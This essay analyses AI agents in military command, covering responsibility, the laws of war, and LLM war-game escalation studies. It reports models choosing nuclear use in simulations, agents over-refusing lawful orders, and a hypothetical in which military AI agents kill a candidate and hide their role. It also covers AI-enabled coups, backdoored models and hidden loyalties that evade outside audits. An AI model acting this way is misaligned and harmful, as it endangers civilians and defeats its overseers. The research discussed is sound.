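*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, CSIS, 2025) argues that military headquarters are too slow. Armies still divide their staffs into sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and so on, much as Napoleon's did. As new kinds of information arrived, headquarters added people to handle it, and those people had to coordinate with everyone else. Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit. *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (Jensen, American University, 2025), a shorter essay, gives the example of static Russian command posts in Ukraine.

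Agents would read incoming material, update estimates and draft options, which the report says would cut decision times "from days to minutes". The report compares three designs. In a Networked Staff, each existing section gets its own agent. In a Relational Staff, competing clusters of agents each run a whole planning cycle in seconds, and the commander chooses between their plans. In an Adaptive Staff, a small human team works with a planning agent, while other agents keep revising the plan as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change. The Adaptive Staff scored highest in all three scenarios: a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing.

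That result is weak evidence of how a real headquarters would perform. In three workshops, experienced officers helped develop the three designs for using language models, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are themselves language models, chose the winner. According to CSIS's summary page for Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor. The report also recommends that officers audit the agents and take over when networks fail, but a headquarters that has shrunk because agents do the reading may not have enough people to do that.

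If an agent does five hours of staff work in ten minutes, the commander can act almost five hours sooner or use some of those hours to check the work. Anyone who defends delegation on grounds of speed has to show that the commander can't spare the time to check. In deliberate targeting, which is planned days ahead, the commander usually has that time.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that fighting across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now moves too fast for unaided human thought. Annett would have people move between being in the loop for decisions that could escalate a conflict, on the loop when speed matters more, and "near" the loop when setting goals and thresholds. That is more sensible than one fixed rule, but someone has to decide when to switch, and a commander under attack may find that hard.

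The argument for delegating to machines because people get tired and frightened is better than its critics sometimes allow. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, replies that it mistakes consistency for morality, since a machine that never seeks revenge can't recognise mercy either. But a machine doesn't need to understand mercy to spare a civilian whom a panicking soldier would have shot. Filler partly concedes this, writing that a commander who refuses a more precise tool accepts avoidable deaths to feel innocent. However, the agents in question mostly sort data and would replace tired analysts rather than frightened riflemen, so the relevant comparison is between the mistakes that analysts and agents make.

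### Commanding agents as subordinates

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, accepts that agents will act out of their commander's sight and asks how to organise that. Nichols thinks "use" is the wrong verb for something that acts on a commander's intent when communications are down. Armed forces already have a method for this, called mission command, in which the commander plans centrally and subordinates decide how to carry out the plan. The article draws on Nichols's hobby of running dozens of agents on home computers to look for underpriced AI hardware, a setting Nichols admits is different from a battlefield.

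Nichols's proposals are more cautious than the title suggests. About six officers would each command a unit of agents for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use kinetic force. Each would keep its orders, model versions and records of human interventions, and would count the sub-agents and taskings that no human wrote. Nichols also argues that the commander must answer for everything, even when tasks are passed down the chain, because an agent has no career to end and no guilty mind.

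These would be good rules for a trial. The analogy between an agent and a subordinate is weaker when it comes to trust. A commander who has seen a lieutenant do something hard can usually assume that the lieutenant can do something easy, but that assumption fails for agents. Nichols reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols recommends certifying agents task by task, which helps with tasks that someone foresaw, but mission command exists to handle the unexpected.

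### Rivalry as a reason

The Pentagon's January strategy relies heavily on the argument that military AI is a competition. "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", Hegseth wrote, in a passage quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The US Navy has since adopted the same preference for speed under a "Wartime Approach" that assesses risk as if the country were already at war, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. An article in Small Wars Journal goes further. It predicts that in a war between armed forces with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly everything), whichever side slows down for human intervention will be shattered.

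Suppose two states can each keep or drop a human check. Each would gain by dropping it while the other keeps it, and each fears being the only one to keep it. Both therefore drop it, although they would be safer if both kept it. This reasoning predicts what the states will do, but it doesn't justify their doing it. It is equally an argument for an agreement between them to keep the check.

To justify dropping a particular check, a government would need to show that its rival has dropped its own or soon will, that the time saved would affect the outcome, that losing this advantage would be worse than the extra mistakes, and that no less drastic measure, such as better communications or more interceptors, would work. The time saved would not help, for example, if the agent fired missiles at decoys. Some reversible responses in cyber defence might meet these conditions. A general claim that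 slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment does not, because it isn't about a specific function. Public evidence about China's use of agents is thin, so judgments about the first condition are often guesses.

Rivalry is an even weaker justification for endangering civilians. A state may decide to accept more risk to its own networks or soldiers because an enemy is moving fast. But civilians near a target had no say in that competition, and the enemy's misconduct doesn't remove their legal protection.

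### Davidovic's argument

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), by a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, makes the most developed case against delegating this work. It covers language-model agents that do data fusion (merging many sensor feeds and reports into one picture) and agents that help manage a battle.

1. Four features make agents good at this work. They take initiative, interpret messy material, set their own sub-goals, and remember earlier events.
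2. The same features move judgement from people to the system.
3. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely explain why one target is struck and not another.
4. Human judgement does its job only if it forms a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
5. So where agents do this sorting, human judgement no longer does its job.

Someone must program older fusion software with its goals in advance, such as raising an alert when a vehicle crosses a line. An agent can take a plain-language order to work out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, and carry it out by comparing scraps of colour from three cameras. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent can treat the mismatch as a clue instead of averaging the two. If its order is to maintain air superiority over a sector, it can reorder its sub-goals when a new radar track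 appears. It can also raise its estimate of a threat because a similar pattern preceded an earlier ambush.

Each of these abilities involves a choice that a person used to make or program. The agent decides how much evidence is enough and when to ask for help. It also turns the commander's intent into sub-goals that the commander may never see. Davidovic describes this as a transfer of "normative and epistemic authority", the power to make morally important choices and to form the beliefs behind them.

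Premise 4 is a deliberately minimal requirement. People want humans in the kill chain for different reasons, including safety, responsibility, dignity and the stability of institutions. The draft text of the UN talks calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" without specifying which reason matters most. Davidovic looks for a minimum common to all these reasons, and proposes that human judgement should be among the first things anyone would mention when explaining why a strike happened.

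The port example supports most of this. If a strike followed, the main explanation would be that the agent trusted one radio message and omitted a radar image, and the officer's approval would explain much less. But the officer could have ordered the agent to attach every conflicting report, and then the officer's own reading of the radar image would be a major part of the explanation. The extent to which Premise 2 holds therefore depends partly on the people who write the order and build the software. Davidovic says that even where code specifies when the agent must consult a human, a language model has to interpret the code. This is true of written instructions, but not necessarily of ordinary software that blocks an action until someone presses a button, which is the kind of safeguard Davidovic later recommends. Such software still can't ensure that the person pressing the button sees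 the right evidence.

Davidovic also states premise 4 in two ways, sometimes requiring human judgement to be a *key* part of the explanation and sometimes only a part. A commander who chose the mission, set the limits and approved the strike probably meets the weaker requirement. The conclusion needs the stronger one, which some people who favour human control would not accept.

In April, Davidovic found no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, the main example, is built around a language-model agent. Two months later the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which made the argument less hypothetical.

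### Three objections to it

One objection is that people exercise judgement before deployment, when they design, test and authorise the system. Filler defends a view of this kind, arguing that a commander who authorises a system to engage certain categories of target within set limits has delegated execution but kept responsibility, provided the system stays within those limits. Davidovic agrees that humans need not decide every step, but replies that an agent which rewrites its own sub-goals and draws on a changing memory puts too much distance between human intent and the result. Filler also says that nobody may use a system they can't reliably understand in the setting at hand, so the two disagree mainly about whether these agents can be predictable enough, which testing can help answer.

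Another objection is that people can supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic calls this objection serious, but thinks the agent makes too many decisions too fast for anyone to follow, so only another agent could watch it. The human would then be judging whether the second agent worked properly, not whether the truck is a launcher. This argument seems right about full supervision but is less convincing about partial supervision. The port agent made a dozen choices that mattered, and a person could review the three or four most likely to change the result, if someone had worked out in advance which those were.

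The last objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this human to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. The officer's omission is the main explanation, even though the prosecutor made the decision.

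The comparison is persuasive about signatures, but the police officer is a person whose judgement, though bad, did explain the charge. Commanders have always relied on staff who filter what they see, so the objection can't be to filtering alone. With an agent, nobody exercises judgement at the filtering stage or can be questioned about it afterwards. The comparison also suggests a remedy. A defendant has a lawyer who will produce the video, but nobody does this for a truck on a target list. A second team with access to the raw data, and orders to argue against the nomination, would fill some of that role, though it would use up some of the time the agent saved.

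Davidovic rejects a ban on using agents for this work as unrealistic, because they are "here to stay". This is close to the rivalry argument, since it predicts what governments will do without giving a reason why it is permissible. Davidovic acknowledges this and leaves open whether a ban would be ideal. Davidovic recommends no longer treating human sign-off as the main safeguard where it has become "window dressing", and putting more effort into testing and into limits that no language model interprets. Governments could follow this advice even if they reject premise 4.

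### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias asked who is to blame when a learning machine does harm. The argument rests on the idea that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control. Responsibility for ordinary machines is simple to assign because the manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it that way accepts the consequences. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

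Matthias then imagines a Mars rover that films the terrain it crosses, records how hard each type was to cross, and uses those records to choose a route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias argues that neither had enough control to deserve the blame, so society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap.

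Most current agents don't learn in quite this way, but their memory fills with material that no programmer saw, so they are still hard to predict.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine is to blame when an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers are not at fault if they warned the buyer that the system might choose wrongly, or if it made a choice they could neither predict nor control. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target. The machine can't be punished, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear the blame themselves. Using the weapon is therefore unfair either to the victims, because nobody is held responsible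 for their deaths, or to an officer who is held responsible for something they could not control.

Sparrow also saw that the problem might remain even when a human makes the decision. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon that software has labelled hostile relies on the software to have identified the target correctly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) makes a similar point about current decision-support systems, which are often peripheral to the debate because they don't fire weapons.

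The best reply is about what a commander controls. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, says that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order the commander could give such that:

- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this definition the commander doesn't control whether the aircraft bombs those particular soldiers, but does control whether people in the area face the risk of a wrongful attack, because that risk depends on whether the aircraft flies. Suppose one flight in 200 leads to a wrongful attack. An officer who orders 200 flights has about a 63% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.995^200), so such an attack would be foreseeable.

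This answers much of Sparrow's worry about fairness, but Himmelreich applies the argument only where the commander has a real choice about deployment. A captain whose superiors insist on using the agent, and who has no way to learn its error rate, has little control even over the risk. Responsibility then belongs to whoever higher up imposed the agent or skipped the tests.

Designers share responsibility if they were negligent or hid a known weakness. *Lethal Military Robots* considers their responsibility alongside that of commanders, and holds that commanders typically remain responsible even when a robot acts autonomously. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. Consent makes it fairer to blame that person, but it would protect civilians only if the same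 person could refuse to deploy the system.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap can't be closed fatalists, and those who think existing institutions can absorb it deflationists. Filler is nearer to the deflationists, and blames any gap on institutions that chose to leave one. A US Navy captain answers for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep. This works because answering for an event differs from being guilty of it. The navy can remove a captain for running the ship carelessly without claiming that the captain steered it into the collision.

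The same approach could work for agents, but institutions can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. Filler uses "moral car wash" to describe how layers of software let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own act. Senior officials can say they lacked the technical knowledge, leaving the blame with an operator who had thirty seconds and one screen to work with. Detailed logs help an investigator find out what happened, but someone must still decide who was responsible for preventing it.

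### What the law asks of a commander

The law of armed conflict imposes three main duties on attackers, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces to articles 51 and 57 of the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts much of this as binding customary law.

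None of these duties bars a commander from using software, but they do affect what the commander must know about it. The legality of an attack depends on the information reasonably available at the time, so an officer who relies on a mistaken report has not necessarily broken the law. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on how often the agent is wrong in similar conditions, what it tends to leave out, and whether there was time to check the report. At the port, an officer with an hour to spare could ask for the latest radar image, but that might not be feasible if the launchers were about to fire.

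An agent can help with distinction by comparing an object with thousands of images, and with proportionality by estimating how many people are in a building. But no formula weighs civilian lives against a destroyed radar, so a person has to judge what is excessive, and a commander who simply adopts the agent's answer has not made that judgement. The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to meet with agents that work out of contact, as ECHOTRIBBLE's are meant to, because someone would have to anticipate the reasons for stopping and build them into the agent.

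Criminal law is harder to apply when an AI agent carries out an attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a machine cannot form criminal intent, and that a commander who authorised an operation long before the attack can deny knowing what the system would do. The state remains responsible because the conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. This can support a claim for compensation, but not the prosecution of an individual. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court holds military commanders responsible for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about. If an AI agent cannot commit a crime, there may be no crime for the commander to have known about.

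An officer who fires a weapon is responsible for firing it, but one whose subordinate fires without orders is usually responsible only for failing to prevent or punish the act, which is a weaker charge. Treating agents as subordinates, as Nichols does, might therefore give a defence lawyer an argument that treating them as weapons would not. Nichols plainly wants the opposite, so any order that adopts this language should state that commanders are as responsible for an agent's acts as for their own use of force.

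### Inherently governmental functions

American law already bars federal agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental" functions, which the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines as those so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. These functions include decisions that significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office lists combat, the command of military forces, and the direction and control of intelligence operations among its examples.

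The rule doesn't apply directly to an agent that a soldier runs on a government computer, because the agent is not a contractor. The rule also governs who does the work, not how they do it, and nobody thinks a missile's guidance computer violates it. A vendor that hosts the agent, updates its model and adjusts its instructions comes closer to violating the rule, because its staff could be shaping official decisions without holding any office.

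The reasons behind the rule apply to AI agents better than its wording does. One reason is loyalty, because a contractor has a private interest that may differ from the public's. With an agent, a government can reduce this problem by owning and controlling the model. Another reason is accountability. Officials swear an oath and can face discipline, and soldiers can face a court martial. Contractors are less directly accountable, but a court can still convict them and an agency can stop hiring them. An agent is harder to hold accountable than any of these people. If accountability is why a contractor may not order an attack, the case against letting an agent order one is stronger.

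Under the 1998 act, the term does not normally include gathering information for officials or giving them advice and recommendations. This large exception would cover most of what the Pentagon says its agents do, as well as the data fusion that Davidovic thinks decides who gets struck. If the rule were applied mechanically to machines, it would reserve final approval for officials but let machines do the sorting that precedes it.

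The 2011 letter is more useful than the act on this point. Under the letter, contractors may develop options if officials set the range of acceptable decisions, can override the contractor, and keep real oversight. Agencies should also take extra care with work "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions, so that the contractor's work doesn't pre-empt the official's decision. An agency could apply the same standards to an AI agent by checking whether the official saw enough alternatives to choose differently, and whether the agency still has people who could do the work without the agent. If either answer is no, the agency has probably delegated more than advice.

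### Where the answer depends on facts

Some of these disputes can be addressed without more data. A rival's conduct cannot by itself justify putting civilians at risk. A signed approval does not show that anyone exercised judgement. A government can decide in advance who will answer for an agent's mistakes. For people who object on grounds of dignity, even perfect accuracy would not settle whether a machine may choose whom soldiers kill.

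Much of the remaining argument depends on how well agents and their reviewers work together. Suppose that four of every 100 targets that human analysts nominate are wrong, and reviewers catch half of these errors, leaving two. An agent makes only two errors per 100, but its reports are so fluent that reviewers catch only one error in ten, leaving an average of 1.8. The final list is barely better. If the agent also nominates five times as many targets, reviewers approve nine wrong ones instead of two. The agent would save lives if reviewers caught enough of its errors, or if it nominated no more targets than the analysts did.

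These numbers are invented, but an armed force could measure real ones before it fields an agent. It would need to plant known errors in lists from both sources and have reviewers check them under the time pressure they would face in war.

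## Unlawful orders and the seizure of power: history and scenarios

An agent that never misidentifies a target is still dangerous if the person directing it has no right to order the attack. Soldiers, police officers and clerks can refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article, argues that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of the army, the police and the bureaucracy, and that agents that would do anything for their superiors would weaken this safeguard. The argument assumes that human refusal has provided some protection in the past, and a few well-documented cases can help check that assumption.

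### Leipzig and Moscow

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Many feared that the police would shoot, because of China's recent crackdown in Tiananmen Square, according to BBC's *East Germany 1989*. Security forces stood ready at the main station to break up the march. The police chief suggested a retreat, and nobody could reach the national leader, Erich Honecker, by phone. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the ruling party in Leipzig, then called off the operation on his own authority, and the forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m., according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*.

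This decision involved more than conscience. Hackenberg told the forces to take no active measures unless the marchers attacked them or turned to "anti-state" activity, according to Chronik der Mauer, a German history site. The interior ministry's chief of staff said the authorities had to accept that they could not push so large a crowd off the ring road. DW reports that three of Hackenberg's fellow local party officials had also joined a public appeal for non-violence.

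Still, when Berlin did not answer, Hackenberg took the decision to be his. If an agent had held the standing order to clear the station, its response to the silence would have depended on a default that someone had chosen earlier, perhaps without considering a crowd of 70,000.

In August 1991 a committee of senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he was ill and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, the White House. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, later said that he and his deputies had refused an order to arrest Yeltsin, and that the commander of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, had agreed to refuse as well (The Moscow Times, *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup*, 2011). Yeltsin credited 20 Alpha commanders with resisting threats of court martial and execution (Los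 Angeles Times, *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men Who Had the Guts to Say No*). According to The Moscow Times (2019), three young men died at the barricades before the attack stopped, and it stopped largely because too many commanders refused their orders.

Some of this testimony is self-serving. Grachev also testified that he had joined planning sessions for the coup earlier that month, and many officers came out against the coup only after it had failed. But there is little doubt that the plotters, who included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, could not get anyone to storm the building.

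### When forces obeyed

Seven months earlier, members of Alpha had taken part in an attack on the television tower in Vilnius, in which 14 Lithuanians and one Alpha member died. KGB officials hid the unit's role, and no senior official went to the dead man's funeral. According to Desk Russie's *Thirty Years Since the August Coup* (2021), members of the unit felt disowned, which probably made them less willing to take the blame again in August. An AI agent might never learn from such an experience, because its operators can delete the memory or start a new copy.

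Forces also obeyed in Moscow two years later. In 1993 Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament by a decree that the Constitutional Court found unconstitutional. Armed supporters of the parliament attacked the mayor's office and the television centre, and Grachev, by then defence minister, had tanks shell the White House, which he claimed to have protected in 1991. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters. The authorities imprisoned him, and the army went in under other officers.

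So refusal is an unreliable check. It worked when many of the people a ruler needed held back at once and the ruler had no ready replacements. Some of them probably held back because they doubted that their side would win. The famous cases are also a poor sample, because nobody has a list of the unlawful orders that forces quietly carried out, or of those that rulers never gave because they expected a refusal. If there were many orders that rulers never gave for this reason, human refusal has done more good than the famous cases suggest, and replacing people with AI agents could remove that benefit without any visible confrontation.

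Disobedience also causes coups. In a typical military coup, officers turn their troops against the government they are supposed to serve. Agents that obeyed only the lawful chain of command would make a coup by colonels harder, but they would make it easier for a president or defence minister at the top of that chain to seize power.

### Three ways to do without cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group could use advanced AI to take power, focusing on three mechanisms.

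The simplest scenario is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a leader. Suppose an unlawful operation needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of warning its intended victims. The chance that nobody warns them is about one in 23,000 (0.99^1000). If agents do most of the work and only 20 people need to know, the chance of keeping the secret rises to 82%. Real people's decisions are not independent, because people watch their colleagues, as they did in Leipzig and Moscow. The decisions of copies of one agent are even less independent. If one copy refuses an order, the others probably will too, and if one complies, there may be no dissenters.

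*Law-Following AI* illustrates the danger with a fictional president who, trailing in a 2032 election race, orders a team of military AI cyber agents to kill the other candidate. The agents do so and disguise their involvement. A human team might have done the same, but the president would have had to find willing people and rely on their silence.

Today's AI agents could replace only some of the people in such a plot. They can compile lists, draft orders and monitor communications, which once took many clerks and analysts. But people would still have to occupy the television station, and East Germany would still have needed police to face the crowd in Leipzig. Replacing people with AI would give plotters much more power if armed drones and robots could do those jobs too.

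Hidden loyalties are a different problem, because the officials who deploy the system don't know whom it serves. An insider at an AI company, or someone who has broken into its network, could train a model to favour a particular person or group while behaving normally otherwise. If several agencies bought that model, the hidden loyalty would be present in all their systems. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a compromised system could pass its loyalty on to later systems it helps build.

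The evidence for this is mixed. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that simple backdoors, in which a particular trigger sets off bad behaviour, are already feasible. They think the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker across many situations, but that later models might have them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a narrow hidden loyalty into small test models and found that testing from outside mostly missed it, while checks of the training data found it. A defence ministry therefore has reason to ask for access to training records, which a supplier may not want to give. The study is weak evidence about large models in service, because an attacker would face more security and an inspector would have far more data to search.

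The third mechanism is exclusive access. A few people who controlled systems far better than anyone else's could use them to plan, break into networks or design weapons, and so overpower institutions they could not persuade. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems. The danger depends mainly on the size of the lead, and a secret lead of a year would be much more dangerous than a public lead of a month. If rival companies and other branches of government have systems nearly as good, they can use them to detect and resist the attempt.

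A plotter using any of the three mechanisms would still face obstacles. Other armed units may resist, the agents may fail at a task nobody could rehearse, and someone may discover the plan in their logs. A new dictator also needs people to keep working. *Law-Following AI* lists resistance by ordinary workers among the things that make a coup less rewarding, though such resistance would matter less if AI did more of the work.

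These scenarios show that a path exists, since each step is possible in principle and some have happened with human helpers, but they give little basis for estimating a probability. Suppose a seizure of power requires five steps to succeed, and informed people estimate the chance of each, given success in the earlier ones, at between 10% and 50%. The overall probability is then anywhere between one in 100,000 and one in 32. Historical coup rates don't narrow this range much, because past plotters had to recruit soldiers. A government can reasonably take precautions without settling on a number, particularly precautions that sacrifice little, but it can't determine from a scenario alone how much military usefulness to give up.

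### Agents that refuse

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building AI agents to refuse unlawful orders. A law-following agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be too risky for that person, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. They don't expect agents to obey every law perfectly. They care most about constitutional and criminal law, especially in government, where an agent would have to pass a test before taking a sensitive role.

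The argument for acting in advance is that punishment afterwards works badly against governments, and worse when an AI agent carries out the act. Suppose a prison warden fakes a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law the prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will usually pay. But an AI warden is not a "person" under the relevant statute, and the state itself may be immune, so the prisoner could be left with nobody to sue. A legislature could fix that gap by letting people sue the government for what its AI agents do, but this would be of limited use against a leader who expected to control the courts after a coup.

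A test would have to measure what an agent does, because an agent could write an excellent memorandum on why an order is illegal and then carry it out. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls for a shift from testing whether systems can perform legal tasks to testing whether they uphold legal rules. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises the further possibility that an agent obeys the law only while it appears to be under observation.

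### Who decides what is illegal

Some orders, such as one to shoot peaceful demonstrators, are easy to recognize as unlawful. But people who seize power usually supply a legal pretext. The Moscow coup plotters of 1991 issued formal decrees and cited Gorbachev's supposed illness. An AI agent that checked only for the right signatures might have accepted their orders.

*Law-Following AI* considers letting an AI agent rely on its own reading of the law, which could lead it to radical conclusions that no court shares. The agent could instead predict what a court would decide, but many limits on presidents and ministers never come before a court. In the United States, the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If agents must accept these interpretations, a president can authorise a seizure of power with a memorandum.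 But letting agents reject them could mean that a company's engineers end up overruling an elected president on a question where lawyers honestly disagree. That is less likely if agents refuse only clearly illegal orders, but they would then carry out many orders that are probably, though not clearly, illegal.

An unlawful order is harder to recognise when the work is divided among several agents. One agent might update a list of addresses, another allocate buses and another draft a notice closing a public square. Each task looks lawful by itself, and no agent sees that together they prepare for a mass arrest. Human clerks have the same problem, though they may learn of the plan through rumours or newspapers.

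The law can also be unjust. East German law gave the authorities ample grounds to treat the Leipzig march as illegal, so a law-following agent might have helped to break it up. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that such agents could become tools of repression in an autocracy. Their proposal depends on the existing legal order being worth protecting, so it is a better defence against a sudden coup than against a government that changes the laws first.

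### Refusing a lawful order in war

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that a weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target can endanger the allies who depend on it. Even a low error rate could produce many such refusals. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 orders are clearly illegal, and an agent refuses all 10 but also 0.5% of the lawful ones. About 500 of its 510 refusals would then be wrong. Commanders would soon learn to override the agent, or ask for a version that doesn't refuse. An enemy could also provoke refusals, for instance by painting a red cross on an ammunition store.

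The right default therefore depends on the function. When an order directs force or surveillance at a country's own citizens, waiting for an independent official to review it will usually do limited harm, and agents that obey any order would be most useful to a usurper in these cases. In air defence, a thirty-second delay may lead to the loss of a ship, so an agent could instead record its objection and let a named commander override it. This preserves evidence for a later trial but won't stop a commander who intends to commit a crime. Some orders will fit neither arrangement, such as a general's request to track an opposition politician visiting a war zone.

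### Who can change the rule

A refusal rule protects nobody if the person it is meant to restrain can delete it. The rule might be trained into the model, written into its standing instructions or enforced by ordinary software around it, and different people can alter each. Suppliers may impose their own limits, but a supplier's employees could also give the model a hidden loyalty. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive a refusal rule that existed only as department policy, so Congress would have to write the rule into law to prevent that.

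Courts present a milder version of the problem, because a single judge's mistake or eccentric theory would have enormous effects if the ruling changed the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such disputes to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Governments could similarly require two institutions to approve any change to the software's refusal rule, and let an outside inspector confirm which version is running. These approvals would also delay repairs to an agent that kept refusing lawful orders, so the armed forces would need a way to take it out of service in the meantime.

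## Language models in simulated crises

An agent that refuses every unlawful order could still help start a war by giving bad advice about lawful ones. Moving bombers forward or answering a border clash with missiles may be legal but still turn a dispute into a war. Researchers can't test agents in a real crisis between nuclear powers, so most of the evidence comes from games in which language models play the leaders or their advisers.

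### How such a game works

In a simulated crisis, researchers describe an imaginary world and give a model a role in it, such as head of state. Each turn, the model receives a report of the latest events and picks from a list of actions, which might range from peace talks through sanctions and air strikes to nuclear attack. Ordinary software, or another model acting as referee, works out the consequences and reports them to every player. At the end, the researchers score the players' actions.

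Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, designed a game that many later studies copy or dispute. Eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. Each day, a copy wrote down its private reasoning and then chose from a list of 27 actions that included sending messages. It could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting scenarios (one calm, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack), for 150 games in all.

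They sorted the actions into six severity classes and gave class *x* a score of 2^*x* − 4. De-escalation scores −2, the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60.

Averages of such scores can mislead someone choosing between models, because fifteen acts of posturing score the same as one nuclear strike. In the calm opening, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points but took no violent actions. Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.4, although 2.6% of its actions were violent and another 0.2% were nuclear.

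### The first experiments

The models in Rivera's games date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. All five escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Some escalation scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but GPT-4-Base, which had no training in following instructions or avoiding harm, used them in about 7% of its actions. This difference is good evidence that such training can restrain a model, and that a version without it may behave very differently.

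Rivera's games had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared language models with people the same year. In its war game, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, advised an American president whose carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. By the second of two moves, a new AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams of six in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up.

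GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. The comparison included so few human teams that it would have missed many real differences. The models tended to escalate more than the experts in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. A later version of *Human vs. Machine* (2024), with 214 experts, reports much the same findings.

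Orders can make an agent more likely to use force even when they tell it to avoid escalation. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. Adding these to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats. The model may have given most weight to the first priority, as a human officer might.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

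In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from its stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received the options as descriptions, without numbers or ranks. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

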